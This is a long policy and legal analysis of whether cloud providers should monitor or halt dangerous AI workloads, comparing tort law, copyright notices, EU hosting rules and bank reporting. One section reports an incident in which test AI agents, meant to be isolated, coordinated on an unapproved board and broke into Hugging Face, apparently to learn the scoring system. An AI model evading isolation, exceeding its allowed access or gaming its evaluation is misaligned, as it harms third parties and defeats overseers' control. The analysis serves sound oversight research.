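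Investigators could learn some things from the same hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that a customer could use confidential computing to prove particular facts about a job, such as that it had run a required safety test, without revealing its code or data. In 2024, Heim and colleagues cautioned that nobody had yet fully validated these techniques in ordinary commercial use. The techniques also depend on the customer's cooperation. A law could require large developers to provide such a proof before they get their machines, but the security company's agent would be too small for the law to cover, and a criminal would have no reason to volunteer.

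Outside measurements may be less private than they seem. Rahman and Tajdari describe their method as privacy-preserving because it uses no code or data, but Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals to work out a model's structure and parameters. A provider that kept very detailed readings to avoid reading its customers' data might store something almost as sensitive.

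### Constitutional limits in the United States

A government could order providers to search their customers' data, or to build a way around the encryption. The US Constitution might prevent this. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable government searches, and the First Amendment protects them from being forced to speak. Courts have not yet decided how either applies to monitoring AI workloads, so Lu reasons from cases about phones, emails and images of child sexual abuse.

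The Fourth Amendment does not normally apply to a company that searches its own systems for its own reasons, but if the government makes it search, a court may treat it as the government's agent. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court distinguished Google's duty to report abuse images it already knew about from a law that would force it to scan customers' files for them. Lu therefore thinks the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would not have made providers government agents, because it would have required them to report only training they knew about. A monitoring duty that required them to search customers' data would carry a much greater risk of doing so.

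Fourth Amendment protection also depends on the type of information. In 1979, the Supreme Court decided that the amendment did not protect the phone numbers a person dialled, because the caller had given them to the phone company. Lu expects courts to treat records of computing use the same way. She thinks they would probably protect encrypted content, because the customer has deliberately kept it private. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption does not create Fourth Amendment protection, because it resembles writing in a code or a foreign language. Lu answers that the Supreme Court has since given more weight to how much private information people keep on digital devices. A customer might also give up some protection by accepting the provider's terms, but courts disagree about when that counts as consent.

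Even when a company has searched voluntarily, officials may need a warrant to look at more than the company did. American appeals courts disagree about whether officials can open a file without a warrant when only software has flagged it. In *Miller*, the court allowed it partly because Google's system for matching known images was reliable. The government would have a much weaker argument if it relied on a danger test whose flags were wrong 96% of the time.

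Under the First Amendment, the government can usually make a business disclose plain, uncontroversial facts if doing so is not too burdensome. The number of operations a customer has performed would probably qualify. Lu thinks a law forcing providers to report whether a customer's model could be used for malicious purposes might not survive a court challenge, because that is a judgment. She also thinks forcing providers to write software to defeat their own encryption would probably be unconstitutional, because courts have recognised some computer code as speech.

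The argument about code is the least certain part of her analysis. Other scholars say that code which simply performs a function is not speech. The issue arose in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to unlock a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled the question.

An order to halt a workload avoids most of these problems, because turning off a machine does not reveal its contents to the government. The constitutional risk comes mainly from the search that might precede the order. If officials already have a victim's records, they may not need the provider to search anything.

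### How Microsoft investigated a customer in 2025

Microsoft has stopped providing some services to a major customer, and says it did so without reading the customer's data. In August 2025, The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

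Smith said that Microsoft had not accessed the ministry's content. The reviewers used the company's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and staff messages. They found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, including records of the ministry's use of AI services and of how much Azure storage it was using in the Netherlands.

Microsoft could tell from these records that the customer was storing a lot of data, but it could not tell from the volume that the files contained phone calls. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not get because of its privacy commitments to customers. Once the newspaper had described what the customer was doing, Microsoft could check whether its own records were consistent with that account.

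A notice duty would work very much like this. A credible outsider made a specific allegation, and the provider investigated and disabled some services without closing the customer's whole account. The process took about seven weeks, which may be acceptable for surveillance that has gone on for years but would be too slow to stop an attack that lasts a weekend. The case also concerned a breach of Microsoft's terms on mass surveillance, so it is weak evidence of whether a provider could recognise a dangerous AI model.

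### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, a group of AI agents whose cyber abilities OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them.

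METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring system worked.

The developer had access to the agents, their instructions and their messages, but still took a week after the attack to connect the agents with it. This weakens the argument that a developer is always best placed to notice a problem, but it doesn't show that a cloud provider would have noticed sooner.

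If the agents had been running on machines rented from an outside provider, the provider might have seen many machines connecting to Hugging Face, but AI developers download models and data from there all the time. An unusual amount or rate of traffic might have attracted attention. If the connections were encrypted, the provider could not have read the messages on the board or the commands the agents sent. Even if it had recognised an attack, it would have known that its customer was running a cybersecurity test and would have had to ask whether Hugging Face had agreed to take part.

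Hugging Face could have answered that question at once. If it had sent the provider the network addresses behind the attack, and they belonged to the provider, the provider could have identified the customer from its records and called OpenAI. At best, this might have happened by 16 July, four days before OpenAI made the connection itself. That would have been too late to prevent the break-in but could have stopped the agents from trying again.

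### Matching the duty to what the provider can see

A capability duty requires almost no knowledge of the workload. The provider needs to know which machines each customer is using, and its billing system already records that. The provider can shut down a machine even when confidential computing prevents it from reading the machine's contents.

A provider can carry out an official order to halt a workload nearly as easily if the order names a customer, an account or a network address. An order to stop every copy of a particular model would be much harder to carry out, because officials would first have to trace each copy on rented machines to a customer.

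A provider can use counts of operations to apply automatic rules, such as Egan and Heim's cut-off for customers who have not passed an identity check. It can also use them to identify a customer whose description of its work cannot be true, such as one that claims to be running a small chatbot but has 30,000 chips working at full speed. A classifier that detects training can give the provider another reason to question the customer. Neither the counts nor the classifier provides enough evidence of danger to justify halting a workload.

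A duty to act on notice is workable when an attack is already happening, because the provider can compare the victim's evidence with its own network records without reading the customer's data. The duty is much less suited to a warning that a model still in training will be dangerous. The person giving the warning would need to supply test results or internal documents, which the provider could do little to check.

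Providers cannot currently fulfil a duty to monitor for every kind of danger. They might be able to fulfil a narrower duty to watch outgoing traffic for signs of known attacks, since they already act against malware and phishing. This monitoring could catch the security company's agent breaking into a hospital, but it would also flag the company's legitimate tests, and the provider would still have to ask which was which.

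## Liability for halting and for failing to halt

A cloud provider that receives a complaint can ask the customer for an explanation, but an attack may continue while the provider waits for an answer. If it stops the customer's machines at once and the complaint proves false, it has hurt a paying customer for nothing. Its choice depends partly on which mistake would cost it more. In the United States, neither mistake currently carries much legal risk, so providers decide mostly on commercial grounds.

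### When a provider answers for a customer's harm

American tort law does not generally require anyone to control what other people do. Courts make exceptions for some relationships, and the best known comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case about a patient who told his therapist he intended to kill a woman and later did. The court ruled that a therapist in that position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. According to the legal site Lawfare, 29 US states now impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 more allow therapists to disclose threats but don't require it, and four recognise no such duty.

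A therapist is trained to judge whether a patient is dangerous and has talked to the patient, whereas a cloud provider knows most of its customers through their bills. A court would therefore have to extend the exception a long way to cover cloud providers. Another Lawfare article, about tort law and AI developers, mentions that tort law might also help to govern cloud providers, but leaves the subject to future work.

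A victim could instead sue the provider for helping the attacker. The main precedent is the Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), which concerned a gunman who killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub on behalf of ISIS. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism law for letting ISIS use their platforms. The family had to show that ISIS committed a wrong, that the companies were generally aware of their part in its activities, and that they knowingly and substantially helped the attack itself.

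The family failed on the last point. The companies had treated ISIS much like any other user, and the family did not claim that the group had planned the shooting on the companies' platforms. The family mainly complained that the companies had failed to act, and the justices said a plaintiff who relies on inaction needs strong evidence of both assistance and guilty knowledge. They also noted that the family had identified no duty to cut off customers who used a communication service for illicit purposes.

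A statute could create that duty for cloud providers. But the Supreme Court added that even if the companies had been under such a duty, breaking it would not have turned their distant inaction into knowing and substantial help. Legislators who want victims to be able to sue a provider for failing to halt a workload should therefore write that right into the statute.

On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in a copyright case with facts closer to cloud computing. Sony and other music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over about two years, a firm working for the music companies had sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying an internet address used to share music illegally. Cox warned and suspended subscribers, and could cut them off permanently after 13 notices. According to Sony, it did so to only 32 subscribers but cut off hundreds of thousands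 for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement it knew about.

A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. An appeals court set that sum aside but agreed that Cox was liable, because it kept serving subscribers it knew were infringing. All nine Supreme Court justices disagreed with the appeals court. Seven of them held that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way, so knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. A plaintiff can prove intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it.

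Neither case settles whether a cloud provider would be liable for ignoring a hospital's evidence of a break-in. One concerned an anti-terrorism law and the other copyright law, while state courts decide most ordinary injury claims. If a court applied the majority's test in Cox, the provider would almost certainly win, because a rented computer has many lawful uses.

A cloud provider would face a greater risk of liability under the reasoning of Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not with the majority's strict limits. She thought Cox lacked the necessary intent because a notice identified only a connection, which a whole household or university might share. She contrasted this with someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot. If a hospital were attacked from a rented machine, its logs could lead the cloud provider to that customer's machine,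 and the provider's own network records could confirm that the attack was still going on. A provider that kept renting out the machine would be much closer to the person who hands over the gun than Cox was.

A provider that knows more about its customers may face more liability. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* suggests that a bank might still be liable for helping terrorists where a social network would not, because banks know more about their customers. A cloud provider could end up in the bank's position if the law required it to investigate its customers. Close business ties might also matter. Crowell & Moring's *SCOTUS Rejects Claims That Twitter, Google and Others Aided and Abetted International* advises companies to consider whether they tailor their services to particular customers. A cloud provider does this when it builds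 a supercomputer for a single AI developer.

Some writers want to increase providers' liability. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite. People who blast are strictly liable, meaning they must pay for the resulting harm however careful they were. Porcaro suggests that a hosting provider and the user of a model could both be strictly liable, and that the victim could collect the full amount from either. He admits that courts have traditionally applied this rule to physical harm, not to stolen data. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says courts that consider AI socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law.

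The Future of Life Institute's *Strict liability model bill* (2026) makes the developers of frontier models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Infrastructure providers are exempt, according to the institute's *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026), so a cloud provider would have no more reason to halt a dangerous customer than it has today. Porcaro's rule, by contrast, might give providers too much reason to halt customers.

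### What a wrongly halted customer could recover

The best-known American dispute over a cloud provider's right to cut off a customer began in January 2021. AWS hosted Parler, a social network that competed with Twitter. Three days after the riot at the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that the network could not control posts inciting violence and gave it little more than a day's notice of suspension. Parler went offline on the night of 10 January, sued the next morning, and asked a federal judge to order AWS to restore its service during the lawsuit.

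In its *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington denied Parler an injunction against AWS. Parler had relied on a clause that gave customers 30 days to correct a serious breach. But the next clause let AWS end the contract immediately if it had the right to suspend the customer, which it did if it determined that the customer was in breach. Parler did not deny that some posts violated AWS's rules, and it acknowledged a backlog of 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence.

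Parler also argued that the suspension could put it out of business. The judge accepted that such an injury might be irreparable, but noted that Parler had admitted money could compensate for much of the harm. Legal IT Insider's *Judge denies Parler’s request for reinstatement by Amazon Web Services* quotes her rejecting any suggestion that the public interest favoured making AWS host such violent content. Parler also could not rely on the constitutional right to free speech, which restricts governments but not private companies.

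This ruling was preliminary and did not decide the lawsuit. The case was also easier for the provider than one over a wrongful halt would be, because Parler admitted that some posts had broken the rules. The security company from earlier examples, by contrast, might be able to produce a signed agreement for every system its agent had tested. A court would then have to decide whether the contract allows AWS to suspend a customer that only appears to be attacking someone. The answer could depend on whether the clause requires an actual breach or just the provider's honest belief in one.

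Even a customer that won might not recover much. Cloud contracts commonly exclude compensation for lost profits and limit damages to about a year's fees. Lawyer Monthly, a trade magazine, says the contracts of newer companies that rent out AI chips vary widely but mostly shift risk to the customer. A large AI developer can presumably negotiate better terms. An accountancy practice that loses its AI agent has no contract with the cloud provider, so it may be able to claim only from the agent's supplier.

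A provider's biggest cost from a wrongful halt is therefore likely to be lost business. A customer worth $50 million a year may leave, and others may follow.

### The provider's threshold

Suppose a provider thinks there is a probability *p* that a workload is dangerous. Call the cost of a missed halt *L* and the cost of a wrongful halt *W*. If the provider lets the workload run, it expects to lose *p* × *L*. If it halts the workload, it expects to lose (1 − *p*) × *W*. Halting is cheaper when:

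*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

Adding *p* × *W* to both sides gives *p* × (*W* + *L*) > *W*, so the provider halts when:

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*)

*L* is an average that allows for victims who never sue, or who sue and lose. If a missed halt causes $1 billion of harm and the provider has a 1% chance of having to pay for it, *L* is $10 million. The table uses invented figures to show how much the law could change the provider's threshold.

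| Legal position | Cost of a wrongful halt (*W*) | Cost of a missed halt (*L*) | Provider halts when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims rarely win | $50 million | $10 million | 83% |
| Provider pays for all the harm | $50 million | $1 billion | 4.8% |
| Provider pays for all the harm but customers cannot sue over wrongful halts | $5 million | $1 billion | 0.5% |

If victims rarely win in court, a provider will leave a workload running even when it thinks the workload is 80% likely to be dangerous. If the provider is fully liable to victims and immune from customers' claims, it will halt a workload that is 99% likely to be harmless. It would then halt every workload flagged by the hypothetical danger test described earlier, whose flags were right about 4% of the time.

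The model leaves out the money a provider loses when it correctly halts a dangerous customer. If the customer's contract is worth $20 million and failing to halt costs the provider $10 million, the provider loses less by leaving the workload running, even when it is certain of the danger. This is an extreme case of inadequate private incentives, which Kraakman made a condition for gatekeeper liability.

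### The threshold that would be best for everyone

The provider's threshold leaves out other people's losses. Including them means replacing *L* with *H*, the harm that halting a dangerous workload would avoid, and *W* with *C*, everyone's total loss from a wrongful halt. Halting a workload is then worthwhile when *p* is above *C* / (*C* + *H*).

Suppose a halt would avoid $1 billion of harm, and a wrongful halt would cost the provider, the customer and the customer's users a total of $200 million. The provider should then halt when the probability of harm exceeds 200 / 1,200, or about 17%. A provider that waits until the probability reaches 83% will halt too few workloads, and one that acts at 4.8% or 0.5% will halt too many. Full liability sets the threshold too low in this example because the provider pays for all the harm from a missed halt but only a quarter of the loss from a wrongful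 one.

*H* includes only the harm that the halt prevents. If half of the dangerous customers would quickly move to another provider and do the same damage there, *H* falls to $500 million and the best threshold rises to about 29%.

The provider will choose the best threshold only if the ratio of *L* to *W* equals the ratio of *H* to *C*. In the example, *H* is five times *C*, so *L* should be five times *W*. If a wrongful halt costs the provider $50 million, the liability for a missed halt should be $250 million. If immunity reduces the cost of a wrongful halt to $5 million, the liability for a missed one should fall to $25 million. Legislators who protect providers from their customers' claims should therefore also reduce the penalty for missed halts. After a disaster, they might instead be tempted to offer the industry immunity in exchange for accepting very large fines.

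Nobody can measure these amounts precisely, so a legislature could not calculate the right penalty. It could instead rely on negligence, the ordinary rule that people must pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A provider would then be liable for failing to halt a workload only if a careful provider would have halted it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for AI developers, partly because it takes more account of a risky activity's benefits to other people. The same argument applies to cloud providers, since strict liability would ignore the hospitals and schools that depend on a customer's service.

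A negligence rule works well only if courts judge the provider by what it knew at the time. After an attack has killed people, a warning that was 5% likely to be true can look like one no sensible company would have ignored. A provider that expects courts to judge it in hindsight will halt workloads on weaker evidence than it should.

Ramakrishnan also warns that fear of liability discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks. This would be a serious problem with a notice duty, because a provider that is liable only for what it knows can reduce its liability by finding out less. It might stop studying unusual traffic or make complaints difficult to send. A safe harbour could counteract this by protecting only providers that investigate complaints. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a similar exchange for AI agents, in which companies receive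 immunity if they accept measures such as outside audits and disclosure.

### Copyright notices in the United States

American copyright law has offered online services this kind of exchange since 1998. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a company that stores its users' files can avoid liability for their infringements if it promptly removes material after a valid notice and has a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. The copyright owner's notice must identify the work and the infringing copy. The company tells the user about the removal, and the user can send a counter-notice. Unless the owner then sues, the company restores the material 10 to 14 working days after receiving the counter-notice.

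The law protects the company from having to pay the copyright owner and, generally, from being sued by the user for removing a file in good faith. The company also doesn't have to search for infringement. Anyone who knowingly sends a false notice or counter-notice can be liable for the damage.

This system can handle enormous numbers of complaints, but many are poor. In 2016, Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield published a study of a large sample of notices, nearly all sent to Google's search engine. Almost a third were of questionable validity, and about 4% concerned material that did not match the copyrighted work. Online services also told the researchers that users rarely sent counter-notices. A company that can remove a file without risk has little reason to check whether the notice is right.

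Cutting off subscribers, by contrast, cost the provider money. Cox had a repeat-infringer policy but seldom applied its final step, termination. A court had already found the policy inadequate, so Cox could not use the safe harbour when the music companies sued.

The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling may have made the safe harbour unnecessary for internet providers. The safe harbour protects them from liability for their users' infringements, but they are now unlikely to be liable even if they ignore every notice. Justice Sotomayor objected that the ruling destroyed the incentive Congress had created, and Cox's own lawyer had agreed at the hearing that the safe harbour would no longer do anything. The majority answered that Congress had created a defence, not a duty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*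 (2026), Congress could respond by changing the incentives or by making some of the safe harbour's conditions compulsory.

An AI safe harbour would have the same weakness, because providers that already expect to pay almost nothing for failing to halt a workload would gain little from immunity. Legislators would first have to make providers liable for ignoring good evidence, or impose the duty to halt directly. Congress took the direct approach to intimate images published without consent in the Take It Down Act, which, as Axios notes, requires platforms to remove validly reported material within 48 hours.

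For AI workloads, a victim could send the provider its logs and a signed statement that nobody had authorised the access. The provider would block the customer's machine from connecting to the victim and ask the customer to respond. If the customer was a security company and produced a signed testing agreement, the provider would restore the connections, and anyone who had knowingly lied would pay for the interruption.

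A duty to halt AI workloads would need very different timing from the copyright system. Losing a film clip for two weeks is usually a nuisance, but two weeks without a working AI agent could ruin a business. Thirteen warnings would be far too many before halting an attack on a hospital. The copyright system also depends on comparing a work with a copy of it, which almost anyone can do, but a warning about a half-trained model allows no such comparison.

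### The EU's rules for hosts

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. It covers companies that store information for their customers, and its preamble lists cloud computing among these hosting services. A host is not liable for illegal material or activity it does not know about. Once it knows, it must act quickly to keep this protection.

Every host must let people report illegal content electronically. A report counts as giving the host knowledge only if a careful host could recognise from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the content is illegal. A host that removes something must normally give the customer its reasons. Hosts must also tell the authorities if they learn something that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety.

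Governments cannot impose a general duty to monitor on hosts, but they can order hosts to act against specific illegal content. Hosts can also investigate voluntarily, and a careful investigation made in good faith does not in itself remove their liability protection. This only partly solves the problem of companies preferring not to know, because a host that finds illegal activity during its own investigation must then act on it.

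The evidence so far comes mostly from social networks and online marketplaces, which must report the reasons for their removals to a public database. The great majority of the billions of entries cite the platform's own rules rather than illegality, so platforms evidently remove a great deal without a legal duty to do so. The figures do not show how many removals were mistakes, and ordinary cloud storage companies do not have to contribute to the database.

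If applied to AI workloads, the European rules would create a duty triggered by notice and expressly ban general monitoring. The duty would arise only if a careful host could recognise the illegality. This would help the security company, because logs of a break-in do not show whether the target agreed to it. A cloud provider might reasonably ask the victim to confirm in writing that it did not agree, which a hospital should be able to do in a few minutes.

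The Act fits stored files better than running programs. A host can disable access to one illegal document, but a cloud provider may have to stop a whole machine to stop an agent. A court also might not treat an agent's attack as something the provider merely stored for its customer. The largest gap is that European hosts don't have to act against dangerous activity unless it is illegal. If a developer is lawfully training a model that could help someone design a biological weapon, the hosting rules give the provider no reason to intervene.

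### Banks' suspicious-activity reports

American banks must monitor their customers' transactions and report those above certain amounts that they suspect involve crime. A bank normally has 30 days to file a report after detecting the activity, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect, but it must also telephone the authorities about violations that need immediate attention. It may not tell the customer about the report. Federal law protects the bank if the customer finds out and sues, though courts disagree about whether this protection requires the bank to have acted in good faith.

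A bank therefore risks little by filing an unnecessary report and a great deal by failing to file a necessary one. If an unnecessary report costs $500 and a missing one costs $100,000 on average (again, invented figures), the bank saves money by reporting anything with more than about a 0.5% chance of being criminal. This is the same threshold as for a cloud provider with full liability and immunity.

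Banks file many suspicious-activity reports, and the US Treasury received about 4.6 million in the 2023 financial year. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 institutions and found in 2018 that a median of only 4% of their reports led to further contact from law enforcement. Banks want lighter rules, so they have an interest in publicising a low figure. The figure probably understates the reports' value, because investigators can search the whole collection years later without contacting the bank, and a report that seemed useless alone may link two suspects.

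The reporting rules do not require a bank to close a suspicious account, and the police sometimes ask it to keep one open so that they can trace the money. But risky customers are expensive to monitor, and a bank that closes their accounts no longer has to worry about missing suspicious activity. In a 2018 report, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that about 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts over the previous three years because of money-laundering risk. Many of the customers affected by such policies are lawful businesses that handle a lot of cash.

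In an AI version, cloud providers would report suspicious workloads to a government agency, which could compare reports from several companies and decide whether to order a halt. This might expose a developer that had split a large training run among three providers so that each saw only a third of it. A mistaken report would also do much less damage than a mistaken halt, because the workload would keep running unless the agency ordered it stopped.

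However, the provider would still have to look for suspicious workloads, and it would have less information than a bank, which can see who paid whom and how much. Banks and investigators have also learned what money laundering looks like from decades of convictions. No similar record exists for AI models that cause catastrophes, so an agency might receive thousands of reports without knowing which deserved attention. A 30-day reporting deadline would be useless against an AI agent already attacking someone, unless the provider also had to call the agency immediately.

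Providers might also do as banks have done and drop customers whose work looks risky. Security testers, biology laboratories and young foreign companies would be obvious candidates, because each would take time to investigate and bring in relatively little money. They would also have fewer alternatives than a shop that has lost its bank account. According to the post on Interconnected, the United States has more than 4,000 banks but only a handful of cloud companies that matter for AI.

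## Customer trust and the cost of wrongful cut-offs

Hospitals, banks and factories put essential services and confidential records on rented machines because they expect the machines to keep running and the cloud provider to leave their data alone. Opponents of a halting duty say it would weaken both expectations, even for customers who never run anything dangerous. A bank that fears an inspection or a mistaken halt might keep its AI systems on its own computers, pay for a second provider as a backup, or not adopt the systems at all.

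### Fear of surveillance and fear of interruption

A law firm may care most that nobody reads its clients' files, while a hospital may worry more that its systems will be shut down. A monitoring duty would worry both, because the provider would look for danger and act on what it found. A capability duty or an order duty would give the provider no reason to read anything, so the law firm could mostly ignore it, but the hospital's systems could still be shut down. Under a notice duty, the provider would check a customer's network records only after a complaint.

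European buyers of "sovereign" cloud services, which promise to protect customers from foreign governments, seem to worry more about surveillance than about being cut off. IDC (2025), a market research firm, found that their main reason for buying was protection against foreign demands for data. Geopolitical risk, which would include a cut-off, was near the bottom of the list in earlier years but rose to a little over a quarter of responses by 2025.

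The fear about data has a legal basis. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction, wherever the companies store it. In June 2025, Microsoft France's legal director told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent, according to commentary quoted by the House of Lords Library. Customers can partly protect their data with confidential computing and encryption keys that only they hold, but neither stops a provider from cutting off their service.

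### Microsoft's suspension of Nayara Energy

In July 2025, Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company with a large refinery and about 6,600 filling stations. The European Union had imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara. Nayara's employees lost access to their official email and the company data they needed for daily work, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025).

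The cut-off probably lasted about eight days. Mint's *A year after Nayara blip, Microsoft promises Indian clients full sovereign cloud* dates it from 22 to 30 July. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* gives a start date of 28 July, but the Delhi High Court heard Nayara's case that day, so the company would have had only hours to prepare.

Nayara complained that Microsoft was denying it access to its own data even though it had paid for its licences in full, as The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reported. Nayara turned to an Indian company, Rediff, for basic email. But Rediff could not recover the messages and files that Microsoft held, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Nayara's Digital Tool Access After EU Sanctions*.

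No lawyer appeared for Microsoft at the first hearing. The Delhi High Court's order in *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation (India) Pvt. Ltd* (2025) gave notice of a second hearing two days later but did not require Microsoft to restore the services in the meantime. Microsoft restored them before that hearing. Thyagarajan reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that Nayara then withdrew its petition, with permission to return to court if there was more trouble. The court therefore never decided whether the suspension was lawful.

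Microsoft later told India's IT ministry that the cut-off happened because an old automated system for enforcing sanctions had treated the Indian account as subject to EU law, according to The Indian Express' *Govt keen firms in critical sectors use ‘Made in India’ cloud systems*. Microsoft had also worried that returning Nayara's data might break the sanctions. It said its senior leaders now review a case before the company suspends a customer.

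This is a worrying precedent for a halting duty because the software's task was easy. Nayara's name was on a public list, and nobody had to judge whether a workload was dangerous. Microsoft still cut off a customer that it later said it should have treated differently. A duty that depended on signs of an attack would give automated systems many more chances to be wrong.

The damage to Nayara is harder to establish. Its lawyers told the court that the suspension had caused severe disruption, but when the services returned, the company reported "no disruption to business continuity". The refinery reduced its output that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. The case concerned office software and stored data, so it offers little evidence of how quickly a customer could recover from losing an AI service.

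#### A second supplier and a much slower court

The German software company SAP stopped supporting Nayara's business software on 24 July 2025, also because of the EU sanctions. Nayara sued in September 2025, and the Delhi High Court ordered SAP's Indian subsidiary to resume support on 21 September 2026, almost 14 months after the cut-off. Business Today's *Nayara Energy gets interim court relief* reports that the judge called the suspension illegal on its face, because the contracts did not allow SAP to stop work over foreign sanctions. He also thought moving to another form of support would be slow, expensive and disruptive.

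SAP argued that the support came from its German parent company, which could not provide it without breaking EU law. SAP appealed, according to Mint's *SAP India challenges order to restore software services to Nayara Energy*. In November, two appeal judges refused to suspend the order and set the next hearing for 11 January 2027, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026).

A cloud provider with a duty to halt workloads could face the same conflict. If a British order stopped a service that Indian hospitals used, the hospitals' supplier might sue the provider in India. British law could protect the provider from claims in British courts, but an Indian judge might give it no more weight than the Delhi court gave EU sanctions.

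### What customers say and what they do

Surveys show that many European businesses worry about losing access to American technology, but some of the companies paying for the surveys profit from that worry. Proton, which competes with American technology companies, used its findings to promote its own backup product (The Drop Times, *Proton Survey Finds 74% Concerned About Losing US Tech Access*). Civo, a British cloud provider, would gain if the businesses that told it they wanted to switch providers did so (*Two-thirds of UK businesses want to switch cloud providers*). Gartner (2025) comes from a research firm that doesn't sell cloud services.

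| Survey | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, May to July 2025 | 241 IT leaders in Western Europe | 61% expected geopolitics to make them rely more on local or regional providers |
| Proton, July 2026 | 1,500 people involved in technology or continuity decisions, 500 each in the UK, France and Germany | 74% were at least somewhat concerned that a US provider could cut them off |
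| Civo, 2026 | 1,000 IT leaders in the UK | 66% would consider changing provider to regain control of data and infrastructure |

Respondents to Proton's *Business continuity survey* were about as worried about an American cut-off as about ransomware, but not in every country. In Britain, about 84% worried about ransomware or another cyberattack, compared with about 71% for a cut-off.

More than half of respondents also said they could not manage for more than a day without cloud and digital services, according to ITPro's *US cloud 'kill switch' is as dangerous as ransomware, European businesses fear*. Two-thirds said they would change provider if theirs blocked them, but only 44% had a written continuity plan that they tested regularly. Many of the others would therefore discover whether they could switch only after their systems went down.

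The Civo survey suggests that intentions are a poor guide to behaviour. Only 15% of respondents had moved to a British provider, and that share had stopped growing. The share who expected to become more dependent on the big American companies rose from 12% to 28% in a year. Civo blames technical obstacles, contracts and cost. Customers might also stay because the American services are better, but Civo competes with those services and has less reason to say so.

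None of these surveys counted customers who left a provider because it had cut somebody off. The International Criminal Court may be the nearest example. In May 2025, the press reported that its chief prosecutor had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. Later that year, the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German product. But the court was a target of American hostility, so its decision is weak evidence of how an ordinary business would react.

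There seems to be no public evidence that many other customers left Microsoft because of Nayara. Mint reports that revenue at Microsoft's Indian subsidiary grew 28% in the 2025 financial year, but that year ended before the cut-off, and the company had not yet filed the next year's accounts. Microsoft says its new sovereign services have attracted more Indian customers, including 22 states. If so, some customers responded to the risk of a cut-off by buying more protection from Microsoft.

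Customers who stay with a provider don't necessarily still trust it. A customer that cannot leave may keep its most sensitive AI work elsewhere, and a survey of cloud contracts would not show that decision.

### The sovereignty objection

On 3 June 2026, the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, partly to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) reports that European companies' share of the European cloud market has fallen from about 29% in 2017. Three non-EU companies have more than 70%, according to Commission figures in Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*.

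Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* describes a proposal that would set four levels of assurance for the cloud and AI services that public bodies buy. The lowest level requires the infrastructure to be in the EU, and the second requires the provider to demonstrate its independence from other countries. The third adds rules on European ownership, control and staff. The highest requires full control of the supply chain, with no interference from countries outside the EU.

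An American company's data centre in Frankfurt might meet the lowest level, but the company would still have to obey American orders. FOTI, a think tank whose findings Dawn reports, similarly warns that the United States could require American providers to stop maintaining their "sovereign" services. It rated 16 of the 28 European countries it studied at high risk from an American "kill switch".

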